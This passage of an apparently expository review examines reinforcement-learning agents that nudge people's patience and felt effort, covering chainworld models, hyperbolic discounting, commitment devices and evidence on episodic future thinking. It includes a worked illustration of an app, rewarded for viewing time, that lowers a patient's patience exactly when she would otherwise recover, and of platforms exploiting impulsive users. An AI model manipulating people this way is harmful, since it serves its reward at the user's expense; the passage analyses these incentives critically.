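- a model-free learner, which estimated the value of each intervention directly from the rewards it received
- a model-based learner, which estimated how often each intervention led to each next state, without modelling the principal's reasons
- an agent that always raised γ_P
- an agent that always reduced the burden
- an agent that chose at random

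The experiments also included an "oracle" that knew the principal's true parameters. When the principals were chainworlds, the chainworld agent matched the oracle in the fewest episodes. The model-free learner needed at least 100 episodes to do better than chance, far more than a real patient would tolerate. When the principals moved around grids of 18, 40 or 70 states that are equivalent to chainworlds, the chainworld agent still adapted fastest, because the number of parameters it estimates doesn't grow with the grid.

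The researchers then violated the agent's assumptions in twelve ways, first mildly and then severely. They report that the agent beat the alternatives in nine of the twelve mild tests, although the averages in their table show ten. With mild noise in the value of the goal, for instance, the agent averaged −5.5 and the best alternative −14.8. The agent lost 50 whenever a principal quit, so that gap is roughly equal to the loss from 18 more principals in every 100 quitting. In the severe tests, the agent had the better average in seven of twelve.

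The exceptions suggest that a designer would have to measure burden and the distance to the goal well. Even mild fluctuations in burden removed the chainworld agent's advantage. The oracle also earned less in that test, so better learning alone would not solve the problem. The researchers suggest giving the agent information that predicts burden, such as the principal's mood. When the agent misjudged the distance to the goal, it averaged −21.2, compared with −15.6 for the best alternative. Misjudging the distance to quitting did less harm, and the agent still did best in the mild version of that test.

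The main results leave out principals whom even the oracle could not bring to the goal, so the averages cover only those whom the interventions can help. This limits what the results can tell us about real patients. The researchers left these principals out to reduce noise, and report that doing so doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

The rewards also strongly discouraged the agent from abandoning the principal. The agent received 1 for the goal, −50 if the principal quit, −1 for each day it intervened and −0.5 for any other day, with γ_A = 0.99. If the penalty for quitting applies once, the agent would rather intervene 69 days in a row than let the principal quit. The largest grid was only ten states by seven, so the simulations tested whether the agent could learn where its help works, but hardly tested whether it would choose to abandon someone it could have helped.

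### An agent that gains from impatience

An agent rewarded for the patient's recovery gains nothing from an intervention that lowers γ_P, but under a different reward the same intervention can be its best option. The following example is only an illustration, and Nofshin and colleagues do not analyse such an agent.

Suppose the app also shows short videos, and its designers replace the reward for recovery with a reward of 1 for each day the patient watches them instead of exercising. She values such a day at 0, like any other skipped day, and deletes the app once she recovers. The app can lower γ_P from 0.5 to 0.3 for one day at a cost of 0.3, and γ_A is still 0.9.

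Suppose she is two steps from recovery. If the app leaves her alone, she exercises today and tomorrow, recovers and deletes it, so the app earns nothing. If the app lowers γ_P to 0.3, she values the exercise plan at 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4 and watches videos instead. She is still two steps away the next day, so the app can do the same again. It earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 a day, worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 in total. Making the exercises feel at least two-thirds more unpleasant would have the same effect on her.

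From three steps away, she skips without any intervention, and the app earns 10. From one step away, the plan is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her even at γ_P = 0.3, so she exercises and the app can't profitably stop her.

| Steps to recovery | Patient without the app | App rewarded for recovery | App rewarded for viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exercises | does nothing | does nothing, cannot stop her |
| 2 | exercises | does nothing | lowers γ_P every day |
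| 3 | skips | raises γ_P | does nothing |
| 4 | skips | raises γ_P | does nothing |
| 5 | skips | does nothing, cannot help | does nothing |

Each intervention carries a penalty of 0.3 for both apps, and the best policy for each has three windows. The viewing app intervenes exactly where the patient was about to succeed without help. A reward for viewing time and the ability to affect γ_P are enough to lead the app to make people impatient, even if nobody designed it to do so.

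In this example, the assumption that effects last only one day partly protects her. The app has to repeat the intervention every day, so it gains only if each one costs less than 1. If a single intervention lowered γ_P permanently, the app would gain at any cost below 10.

### Does it help that the principal already has the goal?

Nofshin and colleagues write that designers must make sure the agent does not manipulate people. They require that the principal already have a long-term goal and that the agent leave it unchanged, which rules out an app that persuades people to want something new and then helps them get it. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, similarly build interventions around goals that users set themselves.

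But the viewing app also meets both conditions. The patient wanted a recovered shoulder before she installed it, and she still values recovery at 10 while she watches videos. The general ban on manipulation would presumably exclude the app, but the two specific conditions don't. A designer would need a further condition on the agent's reward. For example, the agent could be allowed to gain from changing γ_P or the burden only when the principal gets closer to her goal.

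The second condition is also hard to check, because an auditor who sees only the patient's choices often cannot tell whether the patient now values recovery more or finds the exercises easier.

It isn't clear what counts as changing a goal, either. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that agents could also increase the value a principal places on reaching her goal, or emphasise the consequences of quitting. An agent that raises the value of recovery from 10 to 20 leaves her goal the same but makes her willing to give up more for it. The condition allows this if it protects only the goal itself, but if it also protects the goal's importance relative to everything else, it rules out some of the interventions the researchers propose.

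### What the model leaves out

The agent's problem stays simple because each intervention affects the patient for only one day. The agent can choose today's intervention from her current progress, without keeping a record of past interventions.

Habituation, the tendency of repeated interventions to lose their effect, breaks this assumption, and Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that it is well documented in digital interventions. In the four-step example it might do little harm, because the patient needs less help as she advances. The app has to raise γ_P above about 0.71 when she is four steps away, but only above about 0.58 when she is three steps away. The second message could lose 70% of its strength and still work. If sessions often failed, however, the app would have to send repeated messages at the same distance, and it might do better to stay silent for a day so that the next message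 works. It would then need to estimate how tired she is of its messages, which it can't observe, and the best policy might not have three windows.

Other effects can also carry over from one day to the next. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an assistant whose actions affect a person's internal cognitive state, which also depends on its previous value. The assistant receives the reward from the task minus a penalty for each intervention. This objective is much like that of the patient's app, but the assistant has to plan for how today's help will affect the person's thinking tomorrow. When effects last, an agent can also gain by making a principal rely on it, which the one-day assumption excludes.

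The principal in a chainworld doesn't learn, either. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), a worker's skill depends on whether the worker or an AI system does each task. Under the best policy, a low-skilled worker does the tasks that build skill, even though the AI would earn a higher immediate reward. The AI should do repetitive tasks that teach little. An agent that ignores learning would assign both kinds of task to the AI, because practice has no value in its model.

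Later research has extended the framework and related methods, mostly in simulation. *Personalizing AI Interventions in Multiple Health Behavioral Change Settings*, by Marks, Chang and colleagues, models people trying to change several health behaviours at once and examines how the agent's interventions depend on how much it knows about the person. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* studies how to target a limited number of interventions. In a simulation built on data from a platform that helps tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment, its method matched the results of the existing approach with about half the intervention capacity.

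Simulated gains like these may not carry over to real patients. Mandyam and colleagues note that empirical studies of mobile health apps often find small effects. Nofshin and colleagues say that chainworlds are not psychologically verified models of people, and that user studies still have to test the assumptions. In October 2025, Nofshin said one such study was ongoing but gave no results. It tests whether the framework improves people's behaviour in language learning, which she chose because the work is hard at first, the reward comes late, and participants are easy to recruit.

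## Principals whose impatience depends on the delay

In the models so far, the principal multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ_P for every extra day of waiting. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, cite many behavioural studies in which a different curve describes people better. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight

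1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first day of waiting halves a reward's weight, but the wait from day 10 to day 11 lowers it by only a twelfth. An experimenter who asked such a patient about today and tomorrow would estimate γ_P at 0.5, and one who asked about days 10 and 11 would estimate it at 0.92. Neither has made a mistake, because she has no single discount factor to find.

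Present bias is a simpler version of the same idea. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe it as a tendency to treat immediate costs and benefits as more salient than later ones. In the standard formula, an immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β further reduces the weight of every delayed reward. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so the principal discounts only between now and the next step.

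### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose the patient has k = 1 and is three steps from a recovery worth 1. She can instead drop the programme for a video game worth 0.4, which is one step away. This example ignores the effort cost and, like Moore and colleagues, counts a reward one step away in full. Recovery is then worth 1/3 to her and the game 0.4, so she quits. A day earlier, when both rewards were one step further away, recovery was worth 1/4 and the game 0.4/2 = 0.2, so she intended to continue.

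This is a preference reversal. A principal with a constant discount factor never has one, because delaying both rewards by one step multiplies both values by the same γ_P and leaves their order unchanged.

Reversals also break dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP. This method works backwards from the end, multiplying each state's value by γ_P to find its value one step earlier. No single multiplier works for this patient, because stepping back a day halves the value of the game but reduces the value of recovery by only a quarter.

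An agent can get round this by solving the MDP for many constant discount factors and averaging the answers, because with k = 1 the weight 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. This takes a lot of computation, and it is exact only if the same plan is used for every discount factor. If the agent picks the best plan for each discount factor separately, the average value on the day before the choice is 0.29, although neither plan is worth more than 0.25 to the patient.

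### A deliberately pessimistic model

Moore and colleagues ask whether an agent could treat a hyperbolic principal as if she had a constant discount factor. Their agent can accept a penalty to lower her discounting parameter k for one step, which helps steer her past distractions to a goal. They compare this agent's policy with the best policy of an agent that models her correctly. An agent with the wrong model can miss an intervention that she needs or make a needless one. They treat misses as the worse mistake, because she then fails to reach the goal, while a needless message only annoys her.

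The paper calls a constant discount factor conservative if it predicts that the principal will choose the distraction in every state where she really would. It may also predict this in states where she would choose the goal. The paper proves that an agent with a conservative model misses no necessary intervention if the agent also assumes that intervening makes the principal perfectly patient. Whenever she would choose the distraction, the model predicts that she will. The agent then intervenes because the model also predicts that intervening will work, since a perfectly patient principal takes the largest reward, which is the goal.

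In the proof, the agent withholds help only when the principal doesn't need it or it wouldn't work. But an agent may also withhold help because interventions reduce its own payoff too much, and this is more likely under a pessimistic model, because the agent then expects her to need help more often. Suppose the agent gains 1 if she reaches the goal, loses 1 if she takes the distraction, and loses 0.8 for each intervention. If it expected to intervene twice, it would help her, because its total of −0.6 is better than the −1 it gets if she takes the distraction. If it expected to intervene three times, its total would be −1.4, so it would not help. The theorem can therefore be relied on only when the loss from intervening is small relative to what the agent stands to lose if she takes the distraction.

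To find out which discount factors are conservative, Moore and colleagues assume that actions have certain results, that effort costs nothing and that the principal makes no mistakes. If the distraction is m steps away and a goal worth 1 is n steps away, she chooses the distraction when it is worth at least

(1 + k(m − 1)) / (1 + k(n − 1)).

A model with a constant γ predicts that the principal will make this choice when the distraction is worth at least γⁿ⁻ᵐ. The model is conservative if this cutoff is no higher than the principal's own. A lower γ causes more needless interventions, so the best γ makes the two cutoffs equal.

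That choice requires the agent to know both distances, which it often doesn't. Moore and colleagues therefore take the worst case, with the distraction one step away and the goal two, and get

γ_safe = 1/(1 + k).

This is the hyperbolic discount for the first step of delay, where discounting is steepest, so applying it to every step can only undervalue a distant goal relative to a nearer distraction.

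An older approximation, the mean hazard rate, gives exp(−k). It treats discounting as a response to the risk that a reward disappears before it arrives. Moore and colleagues explain that people discount hyperbolically if their uncertainty about this risk takes a particular form, and that exp(−k) replaces the uncertain risk with its average. Because exp(−k) is always below γ_safe, it is also conservative, but it leads to more needless interventions.

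### Three distractions

The patient with k = 1 is again three steps from a recovery worth 1 and one step from a distraction. Under the correct model, the recovery's discounted value is 0.33. The agent values it at 0.5² = 0.25 if it uses γ_safe = 0.5, and at 0.14 if it uses exp(−1) = 0.37. The last column of the table shows an agent that is too optimistic, with γ = 0.7, and values the recovery at 0.49.

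| Distraction worth | Patient without help | Correct model | γ_safe = 0.5 | exp(−1) = 0.37 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | quits | intervenes | intervenes | intervenes | misses |
| 0.3 | continues | does nothing | intervenes needlessly | intervenes needlessly | does nothing |
| 0.2 | continues | does nothing | does nothing | intervenes needlessly | does nothing |

With γ_safe, the agent intervenes needlessly if the distraction is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. With γ = exp(−1), it does so if the distraction is worth between 0.14 and 0.33, a range more than twice as wide. If the agent knew the distances, it could use γ = 0.577 and make no mistakes here.

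The guarantee depends on a good estimate of k. Moore and colleagues suggest estimating it with a questionnaire about choices between sums of money. If the questionnaire gave an estimate of 0.5 for this patient, the agent would use γ = 0.67, value recovery at 0.44, and miss the intervention she needs when the distraction is worth 0.4.

An agent that assumes its interventions work perfectly may also intervene without changing what the principal does. To get her past that distraction, the agent has to bring k below 0.75. It sends its message even if the message only lowers k to 0.8, where recovery is worth 0.38 to her and she still quits.

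### Why the accurate model did worse

Moore and colleagues tested the approximations on 1,000 random MDPs, with five runs of 100 episodes in each. The MDPs had 8 to 20 states, one distraction worth 0.1 to 0.5 and a goal worth 1. The simulated principals discounted hyperbolically, with k between 0.1 and 5, occasionally made mistakes and incurred a burden at every step. The agent received 1 for the goal, −1 for the distraction and −0.1 for each intervention (−0.2 in the paper's appendix). It learned where each action led by counting the outcomes it observed.

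The agents with constant discount factors, including γ_safe, earned more than the agent with the hyperbolic model, even though the hyperbolic agent knew the true k and the true effect of an intervention. Its model predicted the principals' values more accurately but led to more missed interventions. When the researchers gave it the true transitions, it matched an oracle that knew everything, so the problem came from combining an accurate model of the principal with an inaccurate model of her environment.

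Suppose that recovery is four steps away, but the agent believes it is three. The patient values recovery at 0.25 and the distraction at 0.3, so she is about to quit. With the hyperbolic model, the agent estimates that she values recovery at 0.33, so it leaves her alone. With γ_safe, it estimates 0.25 and intervenes. When the agent misjudges the distance, an unbiased model makes mistakes in both directions. Here, failing to intervene when the patient needs it reduces the agent's reward by up to 2, compared with 0.1 for a needless message, so a model biased towards intervening does better under these rewards.

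The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the shape of the discount curve than it seems. The fixed exponential models had two safety margins, a pessimistic γ and the assumption that help always works, and the hyperbolic model had neither. A hyperbolic model with a slightly exaggerated k might do as well. The researchers also started every episode in a state where the best policy intervenes, so that differences between methods would show, but this favours agents that are quick to intervene. Even so, an agent that always intervened earned little, and its needless-intervention rate was 0.8, compared with 0.075 for exp(−k).

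Using γ_safe had the greatest advantage over exp(−k) when principals were very impatient, while exp(−k) did slightly better when they were patient. Fixing γ at γ_safe also beat learning it from behaviour, but the advantage shrank as the goal got farther away. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from γ_safe and adjusting it as data come in. Averaging over more discount factors did not solve the hyperbolic model's problems, and it took several orders of magnitude more computation.

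### Deadlines, smaller steps and detours

An agent can also change the task instead of the principal's impatience. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) draw on an older distinction between attributing a bias to the person and attributing it to the task, and call changing the person "modify the decision maker". They have training and decision aids in mind, but lowering k also fits this approach.

Kleinberg and Oren give an example of the second approach. A student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing is worth 16, and she has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In week 1 she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In week 2, doing one now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3, the two projects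 take 9 units of effort and the reward feels like 8, so she drops the course.

If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, she does one then and one in week 3, and passes with her β still at 0.5. An agent that could change β would have to raise it above 0.6 to get the same result without a deadline. Between about 0.56 and 0.6, she would finish but still leave both projects to the last week, for a total effort of 11 instead of 9. If the higher β lasted, it would also help her in her next course, where the instructor would otherwise have to set another deadline. But a deadline doesn't require anyone to measure or alter how she values the future.

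Dividing a task into steps can help people with many different degrees of bias. Kleinberg and Oren consider a population whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task whose effort costs three-quarters of its reward. If the task is a single step, 25% of people do it. If it is split into two steps, with a third of the effort in the first, 50% finish, and with the best division into four steps, about 71% finish. The total effort is the same in every case, and nobody starts and then gives up.

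These designs can also mislead people. Kleinberg and Oren show that a person may start a task and reach its goal only if the task includes an attractive option that she wrongly expects to take later. They note that this could be deception by the designer, or something more benign, as when a child starts the violin expecting to become a concert player and ends up glad to play at all.

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, by Yu and Ho, presents a method of altering a person's rewards that also covers present bias. Yu and Ho tested their algorithms in simulations and on paid online workers. Unlike Moore and colleagues, they let the person replan as time passes, so the designer can prepare for a reversal.

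A detour can serve the same purpose as a deadline without removing any option. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a principal who asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she would take the wheel, stop and later regret it. The car avoids the shop by taking a route two steps longer. She can override the detour, but will allow it if saving two steps isn't worth the trouble. The car has to predict her impatience accurately, but doesn't have to change it.

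A brief change in discounting may be enough if the task can be finished in one day. Kleinberg and Oren retell economist George Akerlof's story of a parcel he kept meaning to post tomorrow. If posting it costs 10 and each day's delay costs 1, someone with β = 0.5 puts it off every day, but would post it on any day when their β rose above about 0.91. The bias can also vary by chance. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin (2016) draws a new bias at each step and finds that the worst-case cost of procrastination stays bounded or grows exponentially with time, depending on the distribution of the bias. An agent that changes the principal's bias on some days changes that distribution.

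### Commitment

A commitment device lets a person restrict or penalise her own later choices. The day before her choice, the patient with k = 1 values recovery at 0.25 and the game at 0.2. If she foresees that she will quit tomorrow, she would give up to 0.05 today to have the app block the game. Tomorrow she would refuse the same offer, because by then the game is worth 0.4 and recovery 0.33. The agent therefore has to make the offer early. If she does not foresee that she will quit, she sees no reason to accept it even then.

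Commitment uses the patience the principal already has when the choice is far off, whereas an intervention on k is meant to make her more patient at the moment of temptation. Commitment is less intrusive in one way, because she chooses it, but it can still bind her after circumstances change. If she injured the other shoulder overnight, she might have good reason to stop.

Moore and colleagues leave both preference reversals and commitment out of their model, and say it is unclear whether an agent that models the principal with a constant discount factor could plan for commitment at all. One reason to doubt it is that such a model never predicts a reversal, so the agent has no grounds for offering the patient a commitment device. Using γ_safe may be enough to decide when to send a message today, but the agent would miss the reason to have asked her yesterday.

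### When the agent serves the impulsive side

Preference reversals also let an agent profit from the principal. The viewing app in the previous section had to spend resources to lower γ_P before the patient would watch videos. If the patient discounts hyperbolically, an app that gains when she picks the game can wait to offer it until it is one step away. The app only needs to control the timing of the offer and doesn't need to change k. This doesn't work if the patient discounts at a constant rate, because she then makes the same choice on both days.

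An agent can serve a principal's impulsive side even if its designers mean well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive self carries on to the next one with probability p. If it doesn't, the forward-looking self decides whether to leave. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness", from a word for snacks that are hard to stop eating.

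The forward-looking self gets value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also takes time worth W. A session then has an average length of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and is worth, to the forward-looking self,

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user wants. The second covers the ones she goes on to watch after she has had enough, which take up time and give her nothing. The forward-looking self foresees all this and doesn't visit if the total is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

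| Moreishness p | Average items per session | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

If a platform increased p to lengthen sessions, they would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the longest sessions always have zero value to the user. They deliberately leave profit out of the model, but a platform paid by the minute would have the same reason to increase p.

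Moreish content can benefit the user. If v is 2 + 0.8p instead of 2, because moreish videos are also more enjoyable, a session is worth most to her at p = 0.5, where its value is 6. The longest sessions, at p ≈ 0.90, are still worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues show that session length is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Even if the user has no impulsive self, a platform can serve her badly by stretching a short, useful video into a long series.

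A platform cannot infer which situation it is in from session length alone, but it can use other data. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. Suggesting a break is both a test and a remedy, because it gives the forward-looking self a chance to leave, whereas autoplay removes one. If many users leave at the suggested break, the impulsive self was keeping them there.

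Breaks and autoplay change p, which depends on the content and its presentation. They don't change the user's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones, which conflicts with other accounts of welfare. They also assume that watching today doesn't change how much the user wants to watch tomorrow, and mention habit formation as a reason to extend the model.

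## Evidence that people's discounting and felt effort can be changed

In the models so far, an agent can make the principal more patient or make a task feel easier. Psychologists have tested the first of these effects in dozens of experiments on episodic future thinking, in which people are guided to imagine events in their own future. They usually choose more patiently immediately afterwards, but it is much less clear whether the change lasts, or what exactly has changed.

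### Measuring a discount rate

Researchers can't observe γ_P or k directly, so they infer them from choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Moore and colleagues mention as a way to estimate k, is a fixed list of such choices. Suppose one item offers $50 today or $80 in 30 days. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 50 = 80/(1 + 30k), which gives k = 0.02 per day. Choosing the $80 implies a k below 0.02, and choosing the $50 implies a k above it. Items with other break-even values of k narrow the range.

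Other tasks adjust the offers in response to the participant's choices. In *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) offered participants a choice between $1,000 later and a smaller sum sooner. After each choice, they moved the smaller sum towards the point where the participant would be indifferent between the two. They used six choices at each of seven delays, from one day to 25 years, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the seven results.

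A study's finding can depend on how it summarises people's choices. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) had people recall past events before choosing. In their first experiment, this reduced discounting as measured by the area under the curve, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the discount function, but not as measured by the hyperbolic model.

### How large the effect is

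In a typical experiment, a participant describes positive events she expects at several points in the future, then reads reminders of them, called cues, while she makes her choices. A control group does a similar task, such as recalling what happened yesterday.

*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 174 results from 58 studies with 3,882 participants that compared imagining the future with a control condition. The average effect was g = 0.44, which is the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. If choices follow a bell curve, the average person who imagined the future chose more patiently than about two-thirds of the control group. The effect was 0.46 for choices about money and 0.39 for choices about health, such as food, alcohol and cigarettes.

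Publication bias may account for some of this effect. Published studies averaged 0.46, while unpublished ones averaged 0.31, which was not significantly different from zero. A correction that fills in 13 apparently missing studies lowers the overall average to 0.30. A test of whether less precise studies report larger effects also pointed to bias, but several other tests did not. The effect stayed significant after every correction, but the review covers research only up to February 2020, and there had been no large preregistered replication by then.

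The average also hides a lot of variation. According to the estimates of Rösch and colleagues, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4 around their mean. If they too follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven is zero or negative. An agent that assumes its intervention always works, as the cautious agent of Moore and colleagues does, would often be wrong. Some of the variation depends on what people imagine and who they are:

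| Studies in which | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| the imagined events were positive | 0.52 |
| the imagined events were neutral | 0.18 (not significant) |
| the imagined events were negative | −0.18 (not significant) |
| the events involved the delayed reward | 0.71 |
| the events were about anything else in the future | 0.39 |
| participants belonged to impulsive groups, such as smokers | 0.60 |
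| participants did not | 0.37 |

Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024) reached a similarly favourable conclusion in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, a later meta-analysis of people with higher weight.

Participants who guess what the experimenter hopes to find may act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed the purpose of each study. The effect of imagining the future was 0.53 where guessing was hardest, 0.20 in the middle group and 0.38 where it was easiest, whereas demand effects would make it largest where guessing was easiest. Rung, Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, tested for demand effects directly with 254 online workers. Their control group thought about health information, in a procedure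 designed to create the same expectation of change. Imagining the future still reduced discounting more than the control procedure did.

### Whether it lasts and whether people behave differently

Fontes and colleagues followed people for longer than most studies do. They recruited heavy drinkers who had no plans for treatment but already wanted to cut down, which was the intervention's aim. They randomly assigned 34 participants to imagine positive future events and 30 to recall positive events from the previous two days. For four weeks, everyone received two text messages a day reminding them of their own events. Fifty-two people completed the study.

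The future group discounted less than the control group in the two sessions where the cues appeared above each choice. The groups' discounting no longer differed in the session at the end of the four weeks, which had no cues on the screen, or a month later. But the future group reported fewer drinks per day during the weeks of text messages than before them, and the control group did not.

This fits the assumption by Nofshin and colleagues that an intervention works only while the agent applies it. The texts could have helped people on the day they arrived without having a lasting effect that a later test could detect. But they may also have reduced drinking in some way that had little to do with discounting. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, because participants stopped reporting their drinking when the texts stopped. The drink counts were also self-reported, and so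 many breath samples were missing that the researchers dropped their planned analysis of them.

Longer training may have a more lasting effect. Epstein, Paluch and colleagues (2022) studied people with prediabetes in a six-month weight-loss programme. Those who also trained in future thinking discounted less than the control group, both with and without cues. But *Applications of episodic future thinking in patients with chronic diseases*, a 2026 review of twelve studies, includes one that found no significant effect after either a single session or a week of repeated practice, and another in which three cues reduced discounting but one did not.

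The evidence on behaviour outside the task is encouraging but sparse. *It will be worth it, in the end* describes a study in which people who imagined the future consumed fewer calories in a food court. Rösch and colleagues also cite a study of weight loss. *Putting prospection into practice* reports that people who discount money steeply tend to eat more, move less and smoke more, but these correlations don't establish that lowering someone's discount rate would change those habits.

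A money task can also fail to explain the behaviour an agent wants to change. Suppose the patient with the injured shoulder is indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 in 30 days. Her k is then about 0.033 per day, and even the cautious conversion 1/(1 + k) gives a daily discount factor of 0.97. At γ_P = 0.97, with a burden of 1 and a recovery worth 10, the three-session plan is worth 6.2, so she should exercise. If she skips anyway, either she discounts recovery far more steeply than money or something else is stopping her, and the agent cannot tell which from a questionnaire about money.

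### Apps and chatbots

The procedure suits an app because it consists mostly of questions and reminders. Rösch and colleagues found that the effect was almost as large online (0.38) as in person (0.45). *Narrative episodic future thinking reduces delay discounting and enhances goal salience* (Boucher, Skinner and Chan, 2025) also reports reduced discounting in an online feasibility study. But a study of mobile training in the 2026 review found no significant effect on discounting of money or food.

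Studies of newer tools have mostly tested their design. Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking*, built EFTeacher, a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot that writes cues with the user. They assessed its usability and interviewed people who had tried it. Hoffmann, Howlett and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Episodic Future Thinking Intervention (Luminaut)*, developed an app with its future users. Designers can learn from this work what people will accept, but not whether the app makes them more patient.

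van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, ran a much larger trial with 321 first-year students. One group spent about five minutes a day for three weeks with an app in which a chatbot set exercises and the student met an image of herself aged by ten years. Another group met their future selves in three virtual-reality sessions. All three groups set goals, and the control group did nothing else.

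Both interventions slightly slowed a decline in future orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much people think and plan ahead (d = 0.16 for the app and 0.18 for virtual reality, where d is on the same scale as g). Six months later, the three groups had similar scores. The researchers found no significant effect on impulsivity, on self-defeating behaviour such as missing classes, or on grades. The share of students who opened the app every day fell from 41% in the first week to 17% in the third.

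None of these three chatbot and app projects measured discounting over months. Only the student trial ran that long, and it had no task in which people chose between sooner and later rewards. The text-message trial by Fontes and colleagues came closest. It used such a task for about nine weeks and found no difference between the groups once the cues were gone.

### What has changed when choices change

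People can make more patient choices without their k falling. Suppose a participant is indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 in 30 days, and after imagining the future she would need $600 now to be indifferent. Her k may have fallen from 0.033 to 0.022, or it may be the same and the later payment may seem 20% more valuable, because she feels surer that it will arrive or has thought of something pleasant to spend it on.

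These explanations give different predictions for other delays. She used to value $1,000 in 360 days at $77. If her k has fallen, she now values it at $111, but if every later payment seems 20% more valuable, she values it at $92. An experimenter could therefore compare delays to test which explanation is right. This is harder in the design by Fontes and colleagues because participants saw a different imagined event for each delay, and some events may have been more appealing than others.

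Rösch and colleagues discuss several possible mechanisms. Imagining an event may let people feel some of the reward's pleasure early, and looking forward to something can make the wait itself enjoyable. Vivid events also seem more likely and closer in time. If a general shift towards the future were the whole explanation, neutral events should work about as well as positive ones, but the results in the table count against this. Information about the reward can't be the whole explanation either. People learn little about what $1,000 will be worth next year by imagining a holiday, yet events unrelated to the reward had an effect of 0.39.

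People with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, brain regions that support memory, have severe difficulty imagining future events. Yet Rösch and colleagues cite studies in which these patients discount money no more steeply than other people. This conflicts with Gabaix and Laibson's idea that people seem impatient because they picture distant rewards poorly, unless people can also judge those rewards from general knowledge. Prompts to imagine the future don't reduce discounting in these patients. Vivid imagining may therefore be an extra influence on choices rather than part of how people ordinarily discount.

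Kinley (2024) disputes what he calls the most obvious explanation, that people simulate a future reward and so recognise its value. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, suggest that imagining the future lengthens the period people take into account and makes later events more concrete. Lengthening the period would be a change in γ_P or k, or in how many steps ahead the principal looks. Making later events more concrete could be a change in attention or belief.

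The distinction matters to an agent that wants the principal to benefit. If imagining recovery corrects the patient's vague idea of it, it helps her choose well by her own standards. But Rösch and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how good a reward will feel and for how long. A vivid picture can therefore also lead her to wait for something she overrates. Rösch and colleagues add that merely fantasising about a good outcome can make people less likely to work towards it.

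### Felt effort

The models of burden lack comparable evidence. Nofshin and colleagues did not test badges on people, and their simulations used an assumed value for the reduction in burden.

Breaking a task into parts might also make it feel easier. In the student trial, every participant, including those in the control group, set goals for the year, the month and the coming week, so the trial does not test whether smaller goals help. The virtual-reality group reported achieving more of its weekly goals than the control group (d = 0.88), but an experimenter also helped that group set them. The questionnaire asked students whether they had worked hard and achieved the goal, not how hard the work felt. A student who found the work easier might even score lower on the question about working hard.

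Lieder and colleagues (2019), whom Moore and colleagues cite among researchers trying to reduce present bias, use incentives to make the next step of a long plan attractive. A standard way to do this is to award points for each action's effect on the long-run value of the plan. Take a designer who evaluates the three-session plan at a discount factor of 0.9. It is worth 4.58 now and will be worth 6.2 after one session. The patient receives

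- for exercising: 0.9 × 6.2 − 4.58 = 1.00 points
- for skipping: 0.9 × 4.58 − 4.58 = −0.46 points

Including the effort cost of 1, exercising is worth 0 today and skipping is worth −0.46. Even a patient who considers only today would therefore exercise, if a point matters to her as much as a unit of effort. The designer can add the same bonus to both actions so that the patient never loses points.

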